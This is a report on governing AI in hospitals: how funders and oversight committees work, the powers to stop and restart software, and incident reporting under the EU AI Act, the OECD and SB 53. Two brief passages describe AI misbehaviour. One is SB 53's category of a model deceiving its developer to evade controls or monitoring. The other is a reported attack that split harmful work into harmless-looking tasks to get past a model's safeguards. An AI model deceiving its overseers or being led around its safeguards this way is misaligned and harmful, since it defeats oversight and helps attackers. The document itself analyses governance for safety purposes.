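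The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked follow-up questions about all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present. Another team was developing sensors to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. The team promised to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper, which is a weaker commitment because an employer can ignore a paper.

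Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants and heard from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who replied, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. A few had applied partly because of the review, and the study did not measure respondents' attitudes beforehand or whether the funded projects went on to cause less harm. The people who created the review also wrote the study, though they brought in outside researchers for the interviews.

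By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, David Magnus, one of the review's founders, named scale as the biggest challenge. A panel of professors can discuss 40 proposals a year, but a national funder may receive thousands.

Funding rules written for AI are scarce. Gardner and colleagues found none in 2021, although general ethics rules covered some of the same issues. Under the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme, reviewers could write ethics requirements into the grant agreement, and a later audit could reduce or end the grant. Its successor, Horizon Europe, added questions about AI to its ethics form. In the United States, a 2022 law told the National Science Foundation to address ethical and societal considerations in the research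 it funds, as Daily Nous' *Legislation Makes Ethical and Societal Issues Part of NSF Award Process* reports. Two years later the foundation was still asking for advice on how to do this. All these rules concern research, so they give little guidance to an authority that buys finished software for hospitals.

### General Motors and Cruise

In 2023, General Motors (GM) faced a failure at Cruise, a self-driving start-up it funded. GM had bought Cruise in 2016 and later owned about 90% of it. Cruise, whose driverless-taxi business no longer exists, developed the taxis' driving system and ran the service, so it was both producer and operator.

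On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. When Cruise briefed regulators the next day, it tried to show them the full video, but the connection kept freezing. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Cruise's staff did not point out what the officials had probably missed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some employees already knew about the dragging and had not told the colleagues who had to explain the accident.

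California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) reports that Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. It attributed the suspension to how senior staff had dealt with the authorities, but did not conclude that those staff had intentionally misled regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

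GM kept funding Cruise for more than a year after the collision. Meanwhile, nine senior figures left Cruise, including its chief executive, and the company cut 24% of its workforce, Carscoops reports. On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund the taxis. Its stated reasons were growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and it did not mention the collision. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

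California took Cruise's driverless taxis off the road 22 days after the collision, while GM withdrew its funding 14 months after it, officially for commercial reasons. GM had a great deal to lose by leaving sooner. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts its investment at more than $10 billion, and according to Traffic Technology Today, GM's chief executive had once predicted that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. One case cannot show how funders usually behave, but this one shows why withdrawal tends to come late, because stopping gets harder the more a funder has already spent.

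Withdrawing funding is also a blunt response. If the health authority stopped paying because of the fault at Hospital C, Hospital B would lose the software too, even if it worked well there, while Hospital C could keep running it with its own money. Paying for the software does not settle who may halt it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) argues that the law has to determine this.

### When money buys silence

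Funder control can make responsibility less clear. If the authority approves the alarm threshold, Hospital C may come to see false alarms as the authority's problem. One remedy, based on the drug-trial rules, is to write down who decides what. The authority could decide what it pays for and on what conditions, while the hospital decides whether the software runs on its wards.

It is hard for funders to stop people who depend on their money from hiding bad news. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that research funders mostly ask about benefits, so applicants have little incentive to mention harms. Asking about harms directly only partly solves the problem. In the early rounds at Stanford, researchers named possible harms and then argued that they were unlikely, so the panel changed its form to require a plan for reducing each risk.

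A funder can instead pay for reports regardless of what they contain. Suppose the authority gives Hospital C €200,000 a year but holds back €40,000 of it until the hospital submits a comparison of its alarms with the patients who deteriorated. The hospital then receives the €40,000 whether the results are good or bad.

That may still not be enough. Suppose the hospital finds a serious fault and thinks there is a 50% chance that the authority will respond by ending all its funding. Reporting the fault then costs the hospital €100,000 on average. If it stays silent and has a 20% chance of being found out, it risks only the €40,000, which costs it €8,000 on average. To make silence cost as much as reporting, the authority would have to hold back €500,000, which is more than it pays in total.

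The calculation leaves out professional duty and concern for patients, which lead many people to report anyway. But it suggests that the authority should mainly reduce the hospital's fear of losing its funding. At the same 20% chance of discovery, the hospital expects to lose less by reporting once it puts the risk that reporting will end its funding below 4%. The authority could promise that an honestly reported fault will lead to a paid pause and a repair, and that it will end funding only for concealment or for a fault that the hospital fails to fix. Under the drug-trial guideline, a sponsor should similarly consider ending a hospital's participation when significant breaches persist despite attempts to correct them.

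## What an oversight committee does and which powers it needs

The health authority's promise to pay for a pause is of little use if nobody at Hospital C is allowed to order one. The hospital also needs someone to decide whether the warning software should go live on its wards at all. Many hospitals give such decisions to an oversight committee, a standing body that approves AI systems, sets conditions for their use, reviews them and can suspend them. Some committees only study proposals and make recommendations, while the power to stop a system belongs to someone else or hasn't been assigned to anyone.

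### The committee and the bodies around it

A hospital's board of directors is responsible for the whole hospital. It sets the budget and decides how much risk to accept, but it meets too rarely and is too removed from daily work on the wards to choose an alarm threshold.

An advisory ethics panel considers whether a use of AI is acceptable, and management may ignore its advice. West Midlands Police suspended its violence prediction system in 2020 on the advice of its ethics committee, but the force made the decision itself.

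The project team installs the software. Its managers usually judge the team by whether the system goes live on time, and the team tends to disband soon afterwards. The system owner then monitors the software day to day and is often the first to notice a fault, but her reports on the software are partly reports on her own work.

| Body | Its question about the warning software | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
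| Board of directors | How much risk from AI will the hospital accept? | A few times a year |
| Ethics panel | Is this use acceptable? | When someone asks |
| Project team | How can the wards start using it? | Until launch |
| System owner | Is it working properly this week? | Every day |
| Oversight committee | May it run here, on what conditions, and may it continue? | From choice to retirement |

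The committee checks the work of the project team and the system owner, so it needs some independence from both. Banks arrange this in three "lines of defence". Front-line staff control their own risks, a separate risk team challenges them, and internal auditors examine both. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) see a parallel in American hospitals, where several bodies usually share the evaluation of AI (*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). The parallel holds only if those bodies have different jobs. Otherwise, each may assume that another has checked the alarms, and the alarms may go unchecked.

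### The Joint Commission guidance

The best-known American guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, which brings together health systems, technology companies and patient groups. It has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary and blinded reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

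It asks hospitals to have a formal governance structure, written policies and at least one designated person with technical expertise to lead the work. The governance group need not be a separate committee. It could include executives, clinicians, lawyers, specialists in IT, cybersecurity and patient safety, and representatives of staff and patients. The hospital's board should receive regular updates on how staff use AI and on the results.

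When buying a tool, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. After launch, the hospital should keep testing the tool, report errors to its leaders and the vendor, and set up a channel for the vendor to announce updates. Such a channel might have warned Hospital C about the new language model, if the software company knew about it.

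The guidance does not specify who may suspend a tool or allow it to run again. A hospital could follow all seven elements and still leave the doctor on duty at night unsure whether she may switch off the alarms.

In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification for how hospitals and health systems manage AI. According to the trade magazine 24x7, its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The certification does not cover individual AI products. If Hospital C earned it, patients would know something about how the hospital manages AI, but not whether the warning software identifies patients who are getting worse.

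### Members, inventory and risk classes

A committee's charter sets out who sits on it, what it reviews and what it may decide. *Governing AI in Ontario hospitals* (Watts, Newell and Ip, 2026) offers one of the more detailed sample charters. The three, lawyers at the Canadian firm Osler, wrote it after finding that the accreditation standards for Ontario's hospitals did not mention AI.

Their committee has at least eleven members, including the heads of technology, privacy and finance, a senior doctor, a lawyer, an ethics adviser, an AI specialist and a front-line nurse or other health professional. Small hospitals can reduce it to six, and outside advisers can help. Even six people would be a large share of the management at a hospital like C. The committee includes no patients, although the frameworks reviewed in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*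 (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) generally recommend including them. A patient representative may well ask what happens to a patient whom the software scores as low-risk, but is unlikely to spot a faulty data feed.

The committee then needs a list of the systems it oversees. Watts and colleagues want it to include each system's stage of use, risk class, named owners, vendor and contract, conditions of approval, monitoring summary, and next review date. A clinical system must have both an operational and a clinical owner, and the list must give their names rather than job titles. The list must also include tools that staff adopted without permission.

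Two more entries would have helped Hospital C: a deputy for each owner, and the upstream model supplier and model version. The seven fields cover the vendor but not the supplier of its model.

The committee cannot examine everything equally closely, so it sorts systems by risk. In the Ontario sample, the lowest of four tiers covers operational tools such as staff scheduling, which the head of technology can approve. Software that warns when a patient is deteriorating is in the second tier, where the committee makes a recommendation, a senior medical officer must endorse it and the chief executive approves it. The third tier covers systems that produce diagnoses or clinical recommendations by themselves. The fourth includes AI agents that carry out several steps across clinical systems without human permission for each step, and only the board can approve those.

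The borders between the tiers are less clear than they seem. Watts and colleagues put bed allocation in the lowest tier, as an operational task. But when a hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it, allocating the bed is a clinical decision. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI suggest asking how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performs badly. These questions work better than sorting by product type, because the same product can be harmless in one department and dangerous in another.

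### Conditions, measures and review dates

A committee can approve a system with conditions. For example, it could let Hospital C start on one ward, provided the silent trial has set the threshold, a deputy owner is in place and nurses can manage the number of alarms. In the Ontario sample, the inventory shows whether the hospital has met each condition, and the next report to the board must flag any that are overdue. Approval covers only the stated use. If the tool's purpose, autonomy or underlying model changes materially, the hospital may have to classify and approve it again.

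Watts and colleagues distinguish three types of monitoring measure. Outcome measures track whether the system achieves its aim, process measures track whether people use it as intended, and balancing measures track whether it causes problems elsewhere. For the warning software, these could be the share of deteriorating patients flagged in time, the minutes between an alarm and an examination, and the number of medication rounds that alarms interrupt. Watts and colleagues also recommend tracking how often clinicians override the system, because frequent overrides point to a problem with either its performance or the staff's training.

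Small hospitals have too few alarms for such measures to reveal a fault quickly. Suppose Hospital C admits 6,000 patients a year. At the rates in the earlier example, it would get about 684 alarms a year, or fewer than two a day. The new language model arrived on a Tuesday, and a patient came to harm on Thursday night. Even if the fault had halved the number of alarms, the hospital could not have detected this from two days of figures, because more than a quarter of ordinary two-day periods would have two alarms or fewer by chance.

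A daily test would be faster. The hospital could keep a fixed set of invented nurses' notes, run them through the software each morning and compare the scores with the previous day's. If the set included the abbreviation for laboured breathing, the fault would have shown up on Wednesday. The committee should therefore ask how long each measure would take to reveal a failure.

Review dates matter because approval otherwise tends to continue by default. In the Ontario sample, the committee reviews the whole inventory twice a year and the board reviews it once a year. Under a stricter charter, an approval could expire on its review date unless the committee renews it. That would make a busy committee pay attention, but a useful system could be switched off because the committee ran out of time to review it, so the charter should allow a short extension.

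### The power to suspend and the power to allow a restart

The Ontario committee recommends approvals, conditions and retirements, and the executives or the board decide. It has no power to suspend a system. The sample form for serious incidents mentions suspension only as something management may already have done or may ask the board to decide. A night nurse probably could not infer from this who is in charge, though an experienced manager could.

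Giving the committee the power would not be enough, because committees meet too rarely. The Ontario sample requires a meeting at least once a quarter. With quarterly meetings, the average time between a fault appearing and the next meeting would be six or seven weeks. Extra meetings would shorten the wait, but they are unlikely to reduce it to the two days that Hospital C had.

The charter should therefore let other people stop a system on the committee's behalf. At Hospital C, these could be the senior nurse or doctor on duty, the system owner and her deputy. The committee's chair could confirm or lift the stop the next working day, and the full committee could review it within a week. Once the EU AI Act's duties for operators take effect, a hospital will also have to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may put patients at risk. It can hardly do so at night unless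 someone with the authority is available.

Fewer people should be able to restart the system than to stop it. A needless stop costs Hospital C about €400 a night for an extra nurse, while restarting the software with the fault still in it could kill a patient. The people most eager to restart it are also often those who installed or sold it. It makes sense to reserve the decision for the committee, or for a small group of its members who have no part in running the system, and to write down in advance what they must see before they allow a restart.

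Stopping the software too readily can also put patients at risk. With 500 patients a month, Hospital C can expect about ten to deteriorate, and the software flags eight of them when it works properly. In a month without it, staff would not get those eight warnings, although nurses would notice some of the patients anyway. The committee should therefore review every stop promptly, but without punishing anyone who stopped the software in good faith.

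### Conflicts of interest

To address the obvious conflict of interest, Watts and colleagues require committee members to disclose any financial interest in, or advisory role with, an AI vendor and to take no part in recommendations about that vendor's products.

A conflict of interest inside the hospital is harder to see. In their sample, the head of technology chairs the committee, keeps the inventory and approves tools in the lowest tier, so the committee recommends those tools to its own chair for approval. Even without a payment, someone whose department needs a project to succeed is poorly placed to question it.

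The sample has some safeguards. A senior doctor can co-chair discussions of clinical systems, and someone independent of both the vendor and the hospital's management must validate systems in the top two tiers. If the senior medical officer refuses to endorse a third-tier system, the chief executive cannot approve it unless the board's quality committee backs it. Hospitals could go further by choosing a chair from outside the technology department and asking a project's sponsor to leave the room before the vote. The people who know a system best would still present the evidence.

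### One committee for several hospitals

Small hospitals have the most to gain from sharing a committee. Hussein and colleagues found that existing frameworks tend to suit large academic health systems with many kinds of specialists. Chang and colleagues report that hospitals belonging to a larger system were more likely than independent ones to test AI locally for accuracy and bias. The two groups of hospitals also differ in other ways, so sharing may not explain the difference in testing.

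The three hospitals in the example could set up a joint body with members from each. It could combine their data, which would make rare faults easier to see. Hospitals A and B would also learn immediately of a fault at Hospital C. Each hospital would have to give the joint body written authority over its systems, but would remain legally responsible as the operator. Hospital A, with more patients and specialists, could also dominate the votes.

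Alternatively, Hospital A could act as lead operator and review the software for all three. Similarly, since 2018 the National Institutes of Health has required most studies it funds at several US sites to use a single ethics board. One review is cheaper than three, but Hospital A's experience could mislead the others, because at the same threshold a much larger share of the alarms is false at Hospital C. A lead operator can test the software and negotiate with the vendor for all three, but each hospital still has to choose its own threshold.

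The hospitals could also keep separate committees and agree on a shared protocol, with the same tests and definitions and a duty to warn one another. Each hospital would keep control of its own wards. However, Hospital C would still have to find people for a committee, and two hospitals may continue to use software that the third has stopped using. The protocol could require that when one hospital stops using the software because of a fault, the others decide within a day whether the same fault affects them.

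For these three hospitals, a joint body seems best, provided that each hospital can always stop the software on its own wards. After a fault that affects all three, the joint body would decide when the software is fit to run again, and each hospital would decide whether to resume using it. The health authority could fund the joint body without chairing it, since it wants its project to succeed and so has its own conflict of interest.

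### Committees at work

CommonSpirit Health, an American system with 150 hospitals, has a committee with the power to reject AI tools. The 25-member Enterprise Data and Governance Committee includes people from technology, clinical care, ethics and finance. AHA's *Avoiding Missteps*, an account of a panel at the American Hospital Association's leadership summit, describes how the committee dropped the vendor of an AI scribe, a tool that drafts clinical notes from conversations with patients. CommonSpirit was renegotiating the contract, and the vendor could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data. The committee has also rejected 17 proposed uses of AI.

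Those refusals show that the committee can say no, but not how strict it is. CommonSpirit has 260 active AI tools, and the AHA account, which comes from CommonSpirit's own chief information officer, does not give the total number of proposals. The 17 uses were only proposals, and the committee dropped the vendor over the terms of a new contract, not because the scribe had failed in use. The committee would face a harder test if it had to stop a tool mid-contract while hundreds of doctors relied on it.

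Hackensack Meridian Health, a health network in New Jersey, divides the work between an AI Governance Steering Committee, a Clinical AI Advisory Group and an AI & Automation Working Group. This lets clinicians concentrate on clinical questions. Every proposed use goes through a formal review of its clinical impact, risk to patients, privacy and fit with the network's priorities, and monitoring continues after launch. The network's public description does not specify which of the three bodies can stop a tool. Since any of them could hold that power, it is worth stating in writing which one does.

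In April 2020, the AI governing committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, shut off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients that spring, and fever had become a much less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis. As a result, the model, made by the software company Epic, had begun to produce spurious alerts. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the case. One of its co-authors chaired the committee, so this too is an insider's account.

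The model probably also missed many patients with sepsis, which was harder to notice. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on Michigan records from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Staff notice frequent false alerts within days, but a missed case can look like an illness that nobody could have caught sooner. A committee that waits for complaints will therefore hear mostly about false alarms, so it has to look for missed patients itself.

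### When nobody has to approve

The health system of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had plenty of AI expertise but no body that had to approve every tool. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, two general-purpose chat tools that VA staff may use with patient information. In 2025, two offices coordinated AI in health care but had no formal governance relationship with each other. Other offices and local staff could consult them about developing or buying AI, but did not need their approval.

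Staff used the chat tools for clinical work. The inspectors found 135 instructions for the tools in an internal collection, and 79 of them were clinical. The most common tasks were drafting notes and summarising patient care. Officials compared the tools to search engines and stressed the responsibility of individual users. They had not classed either tool as requiring minimum safeguards. Yet the department had classed a dedicated AI scribe, which did similar work, as high-impact, so the scribe needed human oversight as well as testing before launch.

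The department had sorted by product, so the same task received different protection depending on which program a doctor opened. An oversight committee could make the same mistake, but it would at least have both tools on one list.

The inspectors also found little coordination between the AI offices and the department's patient safety centre, and no way to identify notes that AI had helped to write. The department therefore could not readily tell whether those notes had contributed to errors. The VA Office of Inspector General had already warned in January 2026 that the health system had no formal process for reporting and tracking these risks. Its full review in June made three recommendations, on overseeing the chat tools, classifying them as high-impact, and monitoring AI risks through existing patient safety programmes. The department's health chief accepted the last two and agreed in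 principle with the first.

### How common committees are, and whether they help

The best figures on how many hospitals have a committee come from a 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues for the US government's health IT office. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, software that calculates risks or forecasts events for individual patients. Of those, 66% had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. Department heads were accountable at 60%, and IT staff at 41%. At 74% of the hospitals, more than one body was accountable, and a quarter named four.

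About 79% of the hospitals evaluated or monitored at least some predictive AI after introducing it, but only 58% did so for most or all of their models. Another 18% did not know whether they did. This is worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer.

About half of the hospitals responded, and they described their own practices. The answers were weighted to adjust for differences between hospitals that responded and those that did not, but they could not show whether a committee ever met. The survey also did not measure harm to patients, so it cannot show whether hospitals with a committee have fewer failures.

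Researchers have recommended oversight committees more often than they have tested them. For *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (2026), Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues searched more than 10,000 records and found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health care. All 19 stressed the role of multidisciplinary bodies, but their lists of who should do what differed so much that the reviewers could not combine them.

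The review does not report how many of the frameworks have been tested. Only six came from primary studies, in which researchers collected their own data, and that is not the same as testing a framework in a hospital. On implementability, 17 of the 19 scored three or less out of seven. This score reflects how well a document deals with matters such as costs, obstacles and feasibility. A low score does not mean that the framework would fail, but a hospital would have to work these matters out for itself.

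At least one framework has been used regularly. Hussein and colleagues report that Duke University's health system had put 52 models through its own framework, which has several checkpoints between development and use, by the time its creators published it. A large academic system can therefore run such a process, but Duke's experience doesn't show how patients would have fared without it or whether a rural hospital could afford it.

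The case for committees rests mainly on reasoning and a few examples. Someone has to decide whether a system may run, and a group with varied expertise and no stake in the project seems likely to decide better than the project team. Nobody appears to have compared similar hospitals with and without a committee. Such a comparison would be difficult, because hospitals that set up committees probably also have more money and more cautious managers.

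### Slow, symbolic or unnecessary

Critics complain that committees are slow, and some certainly are. If the 25 members of CommonSpirit's committee spent half an hour a year on each of its 260 tools, they would need 130 hours of meetings, or 3,250 hours of staff time. If only one tool in five needed the full committee, the meetings would take 26 hours. One framework in the review by Alami and colleagues sorts algorithms this way, from full committee evaluation to no further review.

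Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, has no separate AI committee. AHA reports that Intermountain's chief executive added AI to the responsibilities of every existing board committee. Teams from several departments evaluate, approve and introduce AI in their own areas, and aim to decide on each idea within 30 days. This is probably faster, and people who know an area make the decisions about it. But the team that approves a system also introduces it, so the team needs an outside check. A hospital could let such teams approve low-risk tools and have the oversight committee inspect a random sample of their decisions.

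The complaint that committees are symbolic is harder to answer, because a committee can meet every month, keep careful minutes and change nothing. The number of proposals a committee rejects is a poor measure of its influence. Stanford's ethics panel rejected none in its first year, yet some researchers said it had influenced their designs, and a symbolic committee might reject a few weak proposals for show. A better test is whether the committee can stop a system that a powerful department wants to keep, and whether its decisions are binding. The committee also needs money for its own tests, or it has to rely on the information that the project team and the vendor choose to provide.

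Some critics accept committees for dangerous systems but think them unnecessary for low-risk tools. A program for booking meeting rooms does not need a committee's approval, but people disagree about which tools are low-risk. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI suggest that hospitals need only check documentation tools periodically. Watts and colleagues class AI scribes, a type of documentation tool, as clinical AI and want clinical tools above the lowest tier monitored continuously. The Department of Veterans Affairs treats its scribe as high-impact.

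Documentation can affect care because the next doctor reads it. At Intermountain, a summarisation tool processed a nurse's note about housekeeping staff preparing a room and wrote that the care team had "cleaned the patient". That mistake was easy to spot, but a plausible error about a drug allergy might not be.

A hospital can list every tool in its inventory, let a manager approve the low-risk ones the same day, and require a new decision when someone wants to use a tool for another purpose. A chatbot approved for drafting emails would then need a second review before doctors used it to summarise patients' records. The committee would not have to discuss the emails, but it would know that the chatbot was in use and whom to call to have it switched off.

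## What counts as an incident and when the law requires a report

When someone at Hospital C notices that the warning software has gone wrong, the hospital has to work out whether it must report the problem to anyone outside. That depends on what counts as an incident, and the main definitions differ.

Suppose the hospital's new language model starts misreading the abbreviation for laboured breathing on Tuesday. This is a malfunction even if no patient on the ward has trouble breathing. On Wednesday, a patient with laboured breathing gets a score that is too low, but a nurse notices his breathing on her round and calls the doctor in time, so this is a near miss. On Thursday night another patient suffers lasting harm, which makes it an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards, calls an event that could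 cause harm a "hazard", which would include both Tuesday's malfunction and Wednesday's near miss.

An incident can occur without a malfunction. For example, a patient may be harmed when a nurse ignores a correct alarm because the last six were false, even though the software worked as designed.

### Four definitions

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports that anyone can add to. Sidhu and colleagues compare its definition of an incident with those of the OECD, the EU AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on developers of the most capable AI models.

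| Definition | Actual or possible harm | How severe | Causal link |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: "incident" | Actual, alleged or narrowly avoided | Any harm to people, property or the environment | An AI system is "implicated" |
| OECD: "incident" | Actual | Any harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of rights | The development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to the harm, directly or indirectly |
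| EU AI Act, Article 3(49): "serious incident" | Actual | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system leads to the harm, directly or indirectly |
| California SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Actual in three cases, possible in the fourth | Death, bodily injury or catastrophe; in the fourth case, a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Depends on the case, such as loss of control "causing" death or injury |

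The database has the widest definition. It relies on news reports and public submissions, so it could not require proof that an AI system caused the harm. A legal definition has to be narrower so that companies know when they must report.

The OECD also defines a "serious incident", in almost the same words as the EU. One difference is that the OECD requires a violation of rights to be serious, while the AI Act leaves out the word "serious".

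SB 53 covers four kinds of event. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if this leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is loss of control over a model, if this causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Under SB 53, a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

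The injury at Hospital C would therefore not count as an incident under SB 53, because misreading an abbreviation is neither loss of control nor a catastrophe. The law could, however, cover a model's deception of its developer even if no one was hurt.

### How the Commission reads the EU definition

The AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. It does not strictly separate incidents from malfunctions, and gives misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and temporary downtime as examples of both. The Act requires a report only if one of these leads to a harm it lists.

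The draft sets a low threshold for harm to health, so a longer hospital stay can be enough. Disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and irreversible, such as when a hospital loses patient records that nobody can reconstruct. A two-day outage that leaves every record intact would not count unless it killed or seriously harmed someone.

Under the draft, an infringement of fundamental rights would be reportable only if it interferes significantly with rights on a large scale, a threshold that the Act does not contain. The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. That is sensible, but a court might not accept the added threshold.

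Under the draft, an incident or malfunction counts as the cause of a harm if the harm probably would not have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect and involve a person's actions, as when a doctor misses a condition because an AI system classed the patient as low-risk.

As described earlier, this test is weak when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If Hospital C's pagers had also failed on Thursday night, the software company would, on a strict reading, have nothing to report, although the same fault could injure someone the next night. A court may have good reason to ask whether a fault made a difference to one patient, but a reporting system meant to give early warning should give more weight to whether the fault is dangerous.

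The draft also excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by users. On a ward where six in seven alarms are false, a nurse's error in ignoring an alarm is predictable, so the exclusion should not cover the resulting harm.

### Hard cases

Bias in hiring often arises from a series of decisions rather than a single event. Suppose a retailer's tool shortlists 30% of the men who apply and 20% of equally qualified women. No rejected woman can tell from her own case that anything is wrong. The OECD definition covers this pattern because it includes a "circumstance or series of events". The Commission's draft lists a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender, but is less clear about one that merely favours men.

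Even if the pattern is reportable, it is hard to say when the deadline starts, because it runs from the day the company becomes aware of the incident. With 100 male and 100 female applicants, chance would produce a gap of at least ten percentage points about one time in ten, even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 of each, it almost never would. A company that does not count outcomes by sex may never become aware of the pattern, and so may never have to report it.

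Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open problem whether a fault that recurs in many places is one incident or several. Suppose the new language model reaches all three hospitals on the same day and contributes to injuries to two patients at Hospital A and one at Hospital C. If each injury is an incident, the authority may receive three reports without realising that they have the same cause. If the fault is the incident, the company might report the first injury and never mention the others.

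According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the EU's rules for general-purpose models let a company group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest one. Grouping works well as long as the combined report lists every injury and every place.

The AI Incident Database would accept Wednesday's wrong score, which the nurse caught, as a near harm, and the OECD would class it as a hazard. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would require a report. EU medical device law defines serious incidents more broadly, to include events that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. If the nurse had arrived an hour later and the patient had needed an extra night in hospital, the delay could have counted as serious harm under the draft guidance.

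The warning software misses one in five deteriorating patients by design, about 24 a year at Hospital C, and these misses are not faults. The draft guidance describes a malfunction partly as a failure to reach the performance stated in the producer's documentation, which would exclude them. But it also lists misclassifications as examples of incidents or malfunctions, without excluding expected ones. A producer could reasonably conclude either that it must report every expected miss that ends in serious harm or that it need not report any of them. The final guidance ought to settle this. It could ask producers to report expected misses as a yearly total and to report separately any miss with an unusual cause.

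### Harm between two systems

In Schnurr's hypothetical hospital, an update to System A's risk scores could leave System C's alarm threshold too loose for some patients. If one of them deteriorates without an alarm, both systems have still worked as documented.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance for assuming that each incident is a single failure of a single system. The paper cites three cases that don't fit this assumption. Pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another and raised prices without any explicit agreement. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between automated trading systems cut nearly a trillion dollars from the value of shares within minutes. In a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the attackers divided their work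 into tasks that each looked harmless to the company's Claude model. The paper calls for the guidance to cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to submit reports.

The draft's wording is less restrictive than this criticism suggests. More than one system can meet its causal test, since the patient might have been safe if System A had not been recalibrated, or if System C had not depended on System A's scores. The Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

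The critics are right about the practical problem. System A's producer sees a successful update and System C's producer sees a threshold that followed its rules, so neither has an obvious reason to think it has an incident to report. The hospital can see both systems and the patient, but the draft does not tell it which producer to inform. The hospital should probably inform both. The Commission could borrow the OECD's phrase "one or more AI systems" and add an example like this one.

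Lawmakers would have to change the Act to make the fuel prices or the flash crash reportable. Better guidance would not be enough, because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include setting fuel prices or trading shares.

### The EU duty step by step

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, which is a high-risk use under the Act. In March 2028 the system ranks a heart attack as minor, the ambulance arrives late and the caller dies. The service identifies the incident on Monday 6 March.

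1. Under Article 26(5), the service immediately informs the producer, then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules on products. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, so the producer should hear by Tuesday.

2. The producer reports to the authority of the country where the incident happened. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the text of the duty. The producer must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. After a death the limit is ten days, and a suspicion of a causal link is enough. If the producer became aware on Tuesday, it has until 17 March.

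3. If the service cannot reach the producer, it takes over the producer's duties. Under the draft, 24 hours without an answer is enough. If the producer has not replied by Wednesday, the ambulance service has to report the death itself, by 16 March.

4. The producer investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. The draft's examples include software updates, new settings, changed log files and overwritten training data.

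5. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It also notifies the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

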